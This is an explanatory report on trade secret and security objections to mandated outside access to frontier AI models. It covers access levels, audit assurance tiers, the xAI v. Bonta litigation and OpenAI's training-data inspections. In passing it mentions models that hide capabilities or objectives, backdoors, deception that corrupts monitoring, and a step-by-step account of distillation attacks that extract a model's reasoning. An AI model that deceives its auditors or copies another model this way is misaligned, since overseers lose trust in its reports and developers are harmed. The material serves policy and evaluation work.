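# Trade secret and security objections to mandated access to frontier AI models

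## What outside access means and what developers say it would expose

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and these developers keep most of what they know about a model private. Customers can enter inputs and receive outputs, but they don't see the model's weights, training data, code, or most of the results of the developer's safety tests. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

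Outside access means letting somebody other than the developer see more than a customer sees. Regulators want it to check whether a company obeys safety law, and litigants want it as evidence. Evaluators, the outsiders who test models and examine safety practices, want it because they doubt they can learn enough from outputs. Developers have begun to grant some access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI granted this access voluntarily, choosing the assessors and agreeing the terms with them. Mandated access, which a statute, regulator or court can compel, raises the same worries and leaves the developer less choice.

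Developers worry that outsiders will take their methods to rivals, that someone will copy the model from its outputs, or that thieves will steal the weights. How plausible each worry is depends heavily on what the outsider gets to see.

### The ladder of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys published evaluation reports and sorts model access into three levels, which evaluators usually call black-box, grey-box and white-box.

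With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads outputs, but can see much more than a customer does. Charnock and colleagues include at this level copies of the model saved at different points in training, "helpful-only" versions that never learned to refuse harmful requests, and the option of switching off safety filters. They also include the raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that developers often withhold. An outsider gains outputs that another developer can use to train a model in the same abilities, and learns which harmful requests succeed.

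Grey-box access also exposes some of the model's internals. A language model writes in tokens, roughly word fragments, and at each step it computes a score for every possible next token. A grey-box evaluator may see these scores (logits) or the probabilities calculated from them, some of the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing an answer), and the safety filters' decisions. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data.

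At this level of access, the secret at risk is the model's architecture, part of which an outsider can infer with linear algebra. The last step in a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to produce one score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. However many prompts an outsider tries, the resulting lists of scores all lie in a space of only *h* dimensions. Someone who collects enough complete lists can therefore work out *h*, which is a good indication of the model's size. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial models in 2024.

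White-box access gives an evaluator the model's full activations and its gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would alter the result. The evaluator can also change internal states and retrain the model towards any objective. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could let someone reconstruct parts of the model or, in the extreme, the weights. They also point out that evaluators can do much of this work through an application programming interface (API), a controlled connection to the developer's servers, while the weights stay there. An objection to giving evaluators a copy of the model is therefore not automatically an objection to white-box testing.

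Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, logs, internal documents and staff. It is separate from access to the model itself, so an evaluator can read every safety document without access to the model's gradients. Charnock and colleagues grade outside-the-box access by depth. For training data, a minimal disclosure names the topics and websites that the developer excluded. A fuller one gives the share of the data with both civilian and dangerous uses. A comprehensive one describes how the developer filters its data, which contractors supply it and how the developer generates synthetic text. For a rival that already has its own data centres, the comprehensive disclosure may well be worth more than the weights of a single model, because it would help the rival build several later ones.

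Short deadlines limit what outside evaluators can do with any of this access. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

### Why anyone wants more than outputs

Stephen Casper and colleagues made this argument in 2024, before the current models existed, in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and Charnock and colleagues build on it. A model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could ever try, so a test that finds no problems may have missed the inputs that cause them. Black-box methods have a poor record at finding backdoors, which are behaviours that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears. When a model does not produce a working exploit, it may lack the skill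 or may be declining to use it, and the chain of thought can help evaluators tell which. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, then test what it can do.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration observed in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that how much access is enough depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to check an application for unlawful discrimination. Finding out what a thief could do with stolen weights requires being able to work with the model as the thief would, and one organisation that responded to the agency's consultation asked for that ability.

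In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured these requirements by training small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out audits. They independently varied the depth of each probe's access to the model, the number of queries it had, and its size.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, because the gap is a property of the outputs. The second task was to detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes with access to only the final prediction scored about 0.50, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, and adding queries or computing power did not help. Detection improved only when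 the probes had access to the raw score behind the prediction and the hidden layers.

The third task, which comes closest to frontier models, was to recognise lies in the replies of four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 100 transcripts and that one layer scored 0.92, slightly higher than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer (0.90). A probe with both 3,000 transcripts and the one layer scored 0.98.

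If one layer captures most of the benefit, a developer could offer that layer and withhold the rest. The probes also worked without the raw layer data. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer over the whole reply and compressed it to 256 numbers, which presumably reveals much less about the architecture. But the experiment is weak evidence on which to base a rule. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each. The lie detectors' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that they had not been trained on, and for some kinds deeper access made them worse. None of the three tasks tests for a dangerous capability. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with weights and training data found a model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not, so deeper access seems to matter a great deal for some questions.

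### What each level of access can assure

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start with how sure an outsider wants to be and work back to the access this requires. They define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | What the audit can still miss | Cost | Feasible |
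|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of API queries to several versions, with chain of thought and logits; written statements from the company | Any intentional concealment; systems the company does not mention | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access; samples of training logs, part of the training data, computing records, interviews across several teams | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
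| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks down to the hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

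Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The trade secret objection starts to carry weight at AAL-2, because the auditor checks the company's claims against logs, data and staff accounts, whereas an AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-2 first requires, among other things, better protocols for protecting intellectual property. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know this work first-hand and would also be among those doing more of it.

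Charnock and colleagues have a similar-looking scale, AL1 to AL3, that describes how much access an evaluator gets, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information. It does not directly measure how much confidence follows from that access. They match the three levels to three standards in the EU Code of Practice ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes). This matching is their own interpretation, because the Code asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

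### What counts as a trade secret

The US federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects almost any business, scientific or technical information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, provided the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU Directive 2016/943 similarly requires that the information have commercial value because it is secret and that its holder have taken reasonable steps to keep it so.

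Kilic (2024) explains in *Into Uncharted Waters* that American law treats trade secrets as intellectual property, while the EU grants no exclusive right in them and makes exceptions, for instance for whistle-blowing. The main international agreement, TRIPS, only requires states to let owners stop others from obtaining or using secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The law is therefore aimed mainly at dishonest competitors, and it is much less settled how far it also protects a company from a regulator acting under a statute.

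Much of a developer's work can pass the two tests. The weights of a closed model plainly do, but those of Llama-3.3 70B, one of the models that Goyal and colleagues audited, do not, because Meta published them. Source code, training methods and data sets may also qualify. The size of a model's internal layers might too, although that claim weakens once outsiders can calculate the size from ordinary API output.

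Smaller facts may also count as trade secrets. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* asks for the five largest sources of new human-written training data and the developer's instructions to those sources, and records "Not disclosed" for both. The sample answer to the question about sources is one sentence mentioning an in-house team and an unnamed outside vendor. Leaving such questions unanswered is not a legal claim, but xAI has gone to court to argue that a California law on training data would force it to reveal trade secrets. Kilic thinks the category of trade secrets has grown too wide, because companies can easily assert one in AI and outsiders struggle to dispute it. She is arguing for new public-interest exceptions, so she is likely to emphasise excessive claims.

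Some of the information developers withhold is sensitive but has little value as a trade secret. For example, knowing that a safety filter misses a certain phrasing would help an attacker a lot but a rival only a little. Developers tend to protect this kind of information and trade secrets with the same clause.

### The three objections

The first objection is that information could leak to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear that embedded evaluators, who work for weeks or months inside a developer's premises and systems, could take proprietary information to competitors. In its strongest form, this objection applies even if nobody steals anything. An engineer who spends four months beside a training team learns which ideas worked and which wasted a year, and still knows this after leaving.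 A non-disclosure agreement can stop that person from handing over a document, but it does much less to stop them from using what they learned to advise their next client, who may never know where the advice came from.

Few organisations can do this work, and they serve several developers. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic and is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could inadvertently carry such tacit knowledge between companies, and Brundage and colleagues note the same concern about shared auditors. Charnock and colleagues judge leaks by outsiders unlikely but give no count of incidents. Evaluators cannot always avoid a developer's secrets by asking only about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the facts that bear on a model's risk are sometimes the ones the developer regards as crucial intellectual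 property.

The second objection is that outside access could help others copy a model through its outputs. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of its abilities. Goyal and colleagues point out that API access alone is enough to distill a model, extract training data and infer features of the model. The copier pays for queries to acquire an ability that the developer may have spent enormous sums to produce. Evaluators ask for raw chains of thought, token probabilities and generous query limits, which developers withhold from customers to make copying harder. Developers made detailed accusations of distillation in 2026. But a copier can also open a customer account, so the strength of the objection depends on how much an evaluator's extra access adds to what customers can already buy.

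The third and most serious risk is that a state steals the weights, because nobody can undo the theft. Brundage and colleagues observe that a thief can run stolen weights without the developer's filters and monitoring. The theft can then harm the public as well as shareholders. Each new account, laptop and visitor gives an intelligence service another thing to attack, and an evaluator with a small security budget may be an easier target than the developer. Security specialists grade the protection of weights in levels, and a developer that hasn't reached the level needed to stop a state has a reason to refuse access to anyone new. But this objection applies only to access that brings outsiders near the weights or the systems that guard them. It gives little reason to refuse a request to read a safety report or to see which data the company excluded.

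### Who receives the information, and who can demand it

Developers often speak of "disclosure" as if it had one audience. It has at least four, and the harm differs with each.

Disclosure to the public is the most drastic because it ends trade secret protection. The law requires that a secret draw value from being unknown, and information that anyone can look up no longer does, however carefully its owner guarded it before. Trade secret law exists to guard against disclosure to competitors, and one competitor can do most of the commercial damage. A regulator doesn't sell models, and telling it something in confidence normally leaves the secret intact. The remaining risk is that officials leak the information, lose it to hackers or have to release it under public-records law. Vetted evaluators fall somewhere between regulators and competitors, because they sign confidentiality terms but also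 have other clients and staff who change jobs.

The objections apply more to some of these recipients than to others. The objection about leaks to rivals applies to regulators and evaluators only so far as information reaches competitors through them. Brundage and colleagues build their proposal on this distinction. Auditors would give full reports to a company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and would publish a summary or a redacted version. The proposal also borrows the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that may read confidential files but has no part in decisions where it could exploit them. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors cover a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods, and according to Reuters the developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Secure enclaves, which are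 hardware-isolated computing environments whose contents even the machine's operator is not meant to read, might one day let an evaluator test a model without seeing it.

Evaluators sometimes don't need confidential information. METR once obtained a formal attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This exposed almost nothing, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

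What an objection has to achieve depends on whether access is compelled or voluntary. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that the leading developers promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. Because the access was voluntary, the developers could negotiate the details. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description of what it gives assessors, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and that it selects the employees Apollo may interview.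 (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The two accounts are compatible, because an agreement can open nearly every category of material and still let the developer withhold a particular item.

Under terms like these, a developer may be able to withhold information just by calling it intellectual property, and the evaluator can challenge that only through whatever dispute procedure the parties agreed to. When a statute or court order requires access, the developer generally has to persuade someone else that the information is secret and that disclosing it to that recipient would do harm.

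## Trade secret claims in court: xAI v. Bonta and the inspection of OpenAI's training data

xAI tried to persuade a federal judge of exactly this in early 2026, and so far it has failed. It wants to stop California from making it publish a summary of its training data. OpenAI has faced a different demand, from authors and newspapers who are suing it for copyright infringement and wanted to search its training data themselves. They asked to see far more than California does, but they had to keep what they saw confidential.

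### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post on their websites a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop each generative AI system that Californians can use. The law covers systems released since January 2022.

The summary must address at least twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from the court's order. The developer must disclose the data's sources or owners, whether it bought or licensed the data, the period of collection, and the date of first use. It must also give the number of data points (a general range may be enough), their types, and whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent. Finally, it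 must describe how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether and why it cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data.

Nothing on the list requires developers to disclose the datasets themselves, the source code or the weights. AB 2013 is a consumer information law and doesn't target dangerous capabilities, but some of its supporters make a safety case for it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless the developer discloses it. That is true, but a developer could probably satisfy the law with a sentence about filtering harmful content, from which an expert would learn very little.

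LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, notes that AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, whereas state laws on frontier safety let developers redact them. AB 2013 also leaves open how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. According to LawAI, California's attorney general had not issued guidance or begun enforcement, and would probably have to enforce the law through the state's general unfair competition statute.

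CAIDP links to summaries posted by OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI posted its own on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, and said that the summary revealed no trade secrets. These three summaries do not show that compliance is harmless, because each company chose its own level of detail, and xAI's complaint is about the fuller version that California might demand later.

### What xAI claimed

xAI filed its complaint on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction on 16 January 2026. An injunction of this kind would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case went on. xAI made three constitutional claims.

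The takings claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI said it held trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning them. It argued that a rival who learned of a valuable source could acquire it, that a rival who knew the sizes could work out what its own collection lacked, and that the cleaning methods would show which data xAI considered most useful. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, the complaint gave the example of OpenAI, which would "almost certainly" acquire an important dataset if it discovered that xAI was using it. xAI argued that publication would destroy the value of these secrets and that California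 offered no way to compensate it for the loss.

The compelled-speech claim rests on the First Amendment, which protects the choice to stay silent as well as the choice to speak. xAI argued that AB 2013 forces it to make statements with particular content. It also argued that the law discriminates by viewpoint, because it exempts systems used solely for security, aircraft operation or national defence. Courts rarely uphold laws that discriminate in this way.

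The vagueness claim rests on due process, which requires a law to give fair notice of what it demands. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point". xAI said it couldn't tell whether the summary should be 100 words or 100 pages, or whether it had to list every website or could just refer to publicly available information on the internet.

The takings and vagueness claims are closely connected. xAI objected to several topics, such as whether the datasets contain personal information, only to the extent that the law demands more than a yes or no. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the complaint objects to naming sources "beyond the Internet writ large". So xAI's secrets are at risk only if California reads the law to require a lot of detail, and California had not said that it reads the law that way. Anyone who thinks a page of generalities is enough to comply will find the takings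 claim weak. xAI replies that it shouldn't have to guess what the law requires and risk a penalty if it guesses wrong.

### Why the judge refused the injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) and several other reports date the order to 5 March, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported it on the evening of the 4th.

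Bernal first held that xAI could sue, even though California had not threatened it. His reasons were that xAI had posted a partial summary and clearly didn't want to add to it, and that the state had declined to rule out enforcement. This was the only point xAI won, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

For its takings claim, xAI had to show that it was likely to prove it had trade secrets. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind him, requires a company to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, and xAI had not done this. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and said that the differences matter competitively. As PPC Land explains, xAI did not allege that it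 had any dataset that others lacked, that its datasets were much larger or smaller, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law* quotes Bernal's objection to xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

The motion has the same weakness. It says that some developers of a legal model might use less obvious sources, such as the website Justia, and that a developer might assemble a private collection of legal briefs, but it doesn't say that xAI did either. It is much more specific about how xAI protects its data, listing confidentiality agreements for all employees, secure storage, access limited by role and time, security alerts, and simulated breaches. This evidence addresses only half of the legal test, because a company can also protect information that every competitor already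 has.

A company can't describe a secret in a public complaint without giving it away, so courts in trade secret cases let parties file the details under seal. A sealed statement that named a few datasets and explained what a rival would gain by knowing about them might have met Bernal's objection, and xAI can still file one as the case proceeds. The ruling establishes only that a general account of how the industry works isn't evidence of a trade secret, which leaves open whether xAI has any.

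The speech claim came closer to succeeding. US courts apply different levels of scrutiny to laws that compel speech:

- Strict scrutiny requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.
- The *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech, requires the law to advance a substantial interest directly and to go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, the most lenient, covers factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures, which must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

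Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they give people information about products they might use, and he applied *Central Hudson*. xAI had argued that the information is useless to consumers and helps only competitors, which Bernal thought "strains credulity". He suggested that someone who wants medical answers from a model might reasonably want to know whether the developer trained it on medical data. But he also thought further evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use, or that the law demands more than it needs to. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires. Lawfare observes that he reviewed AB 2013 more searchingly than courts have traditionally reviewed regulatory disclosure laws. A developer challenging a similar law may therefore do better by arguing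 about speech than about trade secrets.

Bernal found the vagueness claim less persuasive. xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint, and the twelve topics show roughly what a summary should contain. xAI also asked whether the law covers systems licensed from other companies, but it had not alleged that it has any such systems.

### When publishing a secret is a taking

The takings claim failed because xAI had not proven that it had a trade secret, so whether AB 2013 would take xAI's property if xAI did prove one remains open. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*

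To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and hand over data on health, safety and environmental effects. Congress had allowed the agency to use one company's data when assessing a competitor's product, and to publish some of the data. Monsanto said that this took its trade secrets.

The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. The owner's right consists in keeping others out, so once others know the secret, the owner has lost it. To decide whether a taking had occurred, the Court looked at the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and whether it interfered with expectations on which the owner had reasonably relied when it invested. These are known as the *Penn Central* factors, after a 1978 case. In *Monsanto* the owner's expectations settled the matter, and they depended on when the company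 had submitted its data:

- Before October 1972, the pesticide statute did not promise confidentiality. Monsanto had no good reason to expect it, so disclosure was not a taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute let companies mark their submissions as trade secrets and promised not to disclose them. Monsanto had relied on that promise, so breaking it would be a taking.
- After September 1978, the statute said openly how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto knew this when it applied for registration, so it had accepted disclosure as a condition of selling a regulated product.

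Advance notice matters because it lets a company know what it will give up before deciding whether to proceed. A promise of confidentiality creates an expectation that the government must either honour or pay for. The Court also refused to block the statute, even for the data Monsanto had submitted under the promise, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston did not accept that a state can take any trade secret as long as it gives notice first. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each cigarette brand in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if it found that doing so could reduce health risks. The court held that the scheme was an unconstitutional taking of the companies' closely guarded recipes. The lead opinion stressed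 that publication would make the recipes much easier to copy and that the state had shown only a possible health benefit. It also distinguished *Monsanto* because Massachusetts was giving the companies nothing in return for their secrets except permission to keep selling a lawful product.

xAI relies on both cases. At the hearing it also compared training data to ingredients, according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief for California. The comparison with *Reilly* is good in one respect, because both laws lead to publication and neither pays for it. It is weaker on how much the public learns. A list of ingredients ranked by weight comes close to a recipe, while AB 2013 accepts general ranges for size and a high-level account of everything else. *Reilly* also doesn't bind courts in California.

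*Monsanto* is a harder precedent for xAI, because what the company could expect about disclosure changed over time. It began developing models in March and April 2023, and California's legislature didn't introduce AB 2013 until January 2024. xAI can fairly say that it had no warning when it assembled the data for Grok-1, which it released in November 2023. But it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in February and July 2025, after the governor had signed the law. By then it knew that California would require a summary of the training data, though it may have collected some of that data earlier. Under *Monsanto*'s reasoning, xAI's claim should be strongest for its oldest models, whose datasets are presumably also the least valuable to a rival today.

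xAI has two ways round this. One is to argue that AB 2013 is a taking in itself, whatever xAI expected. For this it relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. xAI argues that making a company reveal a secret likewise removes its right to exclude others. *Monsanto* describes the property right in the same terms, but the Court went on to weigh the company's expectations anyway, so xAI needs judges to extend *Cedar Point* to information.

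The other is to argue, as in *Reilly*, that permission to sell an ordinary product isn't a benefit for which the state can demand a trade secret. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, when it described *Monsanto* as a case about licences to sell dangerous chemicals. Much could then depend on whether a court treats an AI model as a dangerous product, like a pesticide, or an ordinary one, like raisins. AB 2013 doesn't help California here, since it covers harmless and dangerous systems alike and grants no licence. A statute that licensed only models with dangerous capabilities, and required safety data in return, would be much closer to *Monsanto*.

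The government can also avoid most of the problem by receiving the information in confidence. In *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that required drug companies to report information about their prices to a state agency, which then published it unless it was a confidential trade secret. xAI contrasts this law with AB 2013, which gives a company no way to mark anything as confidential. This seems to be the strongest point in xAI's takings argument, but it would have much less force against a law that let only a regulator see the material.

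### The appeal

xAI appealed in March 2026. In its opening brief it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Much of the argument since then has been about speech. xAI says that commercial speech means speech that proposes a transaction, and that it has no commercial motive to publish facts it would rather keep to itself. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology reply that this would also exempt warnings about drug interactions and tobacco, since no seller wants to publish those either. They and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, whose position Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises, want the court to apply a more lenient test than Bernal did.

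The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent rulings on disclosure of drug prices and climate data. The climate ruling, issued on 9 November, partly supports each side. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked requirements to report emissions across their supply chains and to assess their financial risk from climate change. Most of AB 2013's topics look like the emissions reporting the court allowed, because they cover facts about a company's own product. The requirement to explain how datasets "further the intended purpose" of a system leaves more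 room for judgement, and xAI has singled it out.

The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). AB 2013 remains in force during the appeal. Even if xAI loses the appeal, it can return to Bernal's court with better evidence, because the appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction.

### How the copyright plaintiffs inspected OpenAI's data

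xAI argued that courts recognise trade secrets in training data, citing an order of 24 September 2024 in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit that a group of authors brought in San Francisco. The order protects OpenAI's data from public disclosure, but its purpose was to let the plaintiffs inspect that data, which makes it an odd precedent for a company that wants to disclose less.

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Trade secrets are not automatically exempt, but the court usually issues a protective order that limits who may see them and forbids their use outside the case. The authors suing OpenAI needed to find out whether it had trained its models on their books, and OpenAI was unwilling to hand over copies of its datasets. The two sides agreed on an inspection protocol, which the court adopted.

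OpenAI provided the data at its San Francisco office, in a secured room, on a computer with no connection to the internet or other networks. The authors' lawyers and experts had to sign a confidentiality undertaking, show identification and sign a visitors' log before entering. They could not bring in their own phones, cameras or computers. They could take notes on a computer that OpenAI supplied and transfer them to another device under supervision at the end of the day, but they could not copy training data into the notes.

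The New York Times and other newspapers, which had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, inspected training data under a different arrangement. OpenAI gave them two virtual machines, and their experts wrote programs to search the datasets for newspaper articles. In a letter to the court on 20 November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on these searches since the start of the month. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to work out where their articles had gone into OpenAI's models. They estimated that they had lost a week of work.

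The newspapers said they had no reason to think that OpenAI had done this deliberately. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's configuration that the newspapers had requested, and denied that any files had been lost. Whoever was right, the dispute showed that an inspector who must work on the developer's machines, and cannot take copies away, depends on the developer to keep the results safe. The newspapers argued that OpenAI was better placed to run the searches itself, but they would then have had to trust their opponent's account of what it found.

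No leak of training data from these inspections appears to have been reported. This is only modest evidence that the precautions work, because few people took part and they had professional reasons to comply. A lawyer who breaches a protective order, for example, risks court sanctions. The lack of reported leaks is weaker evidence that experts did not carry away tacit knowledge.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

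The newspapers also wanted records of ChatGPT's answers to users. These could show how often it reproduced their articles, and would help answer OpenAI's accusation that the newspapers had manipulated the chatbot to produce the examples in their complaint. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations. The newspapers asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million.

OpenAI later proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this on 7 November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing information that could identify users. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. She refused in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

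The judges reasoned that conversations without copied text were also relevant. OpenAI's defence was fair use, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for and whether it competes with newspapers, and neither could be determined from a sample of only suspicious conversations. As for privacy, the court had already cut the number of conversations drastically, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and the protective order would cover whatever remained. Stein also held that the law did not require Wang to choose the least intrusive option.

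OpenAI's main objection here was about its users' privacy, not its trade secrets, so the ruling is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a developer's methods. But the judges rejected an arrangement that developers often prefer, in which the company searches its own records and gives outsiders what it considers relevant.

### Publication and confidential inspection

In xAI's case, the information goes to everyone, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If xAI does have a secret in its choice of datasets, no later ruling could restore it once xAI had posted it. In the copyright suits, the plaintiffs' experts could search the actual data, which reveals far more than a summary, but OpenAI's secrets remained legally protected. The plaintiffs were hostile to OpenAI, but they were not trying to build a frontier model, and a judge could punish them for misusing what they saw.

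The law treats publication and confidential inspection differently. xAI must argue that publication takes its property, and *Monsanto* and *Reilly* show that a company can win that argument if it proves it has a valuable secret and had good reason to expect the state to respect it. OpenAI could not prevent an inspection just by showing that its data was valuable and secret, because the court could order an inspection that kept the data secret. OpenAI could argue only about the conditions of the inspection, such as the room, the machines and note-taking.

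xAI can't simply ask California for the same treatment. AB 2013 is supposed to inform the public, and a consumer choosing between chatbots gains nothing from a summary that only approved experts may read. A regulator checking a developer's safety claims doesn't need the public to see the evidence, so it could use a locked room.

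## Copying a model through its outputs: the 2026 distillation complaints

OpenAI could protect its training data by keeping it in a locked room, because the data never had to leave. A model's outputs are harder to protect because developers sell them to customers, and a rival can pose as a customer. During 2026, American developers accused Chinese companies of copying their models this way on a very large scale. Whether that justifies restricting evaluators depends on how the copying worked.

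### How distillation works

A copier first writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants to copy, such as repairing software. It sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict each saved answer, token by token, from the prompt. Each wrong prediction slightly changes the student's weights, and after enough examples the student's answers resemble the teacher's. The copier never needs the teacher's weights, and the two models can have different architectures.

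A copier can use a model's grades as well as its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and is trained to give more like the ones that score well.

The teacher's reasoning is usually more useful to a student than its answers. If the prompt is a hard maths problem and the answer is 204, a student trained on the answer alone has one number to predict, and may just memorise it. If the copier also has 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the student has 2,000 predictions to learn from. The reasoning shows how to break the problem up, check a step and abandon an approach that isn't working, and these habits carry over to other problems.

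According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces a plausible reconstruction, which may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer. In September, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Alibaba had added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba then converted the transcripts into training data for its Qwen models.

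### The accusations

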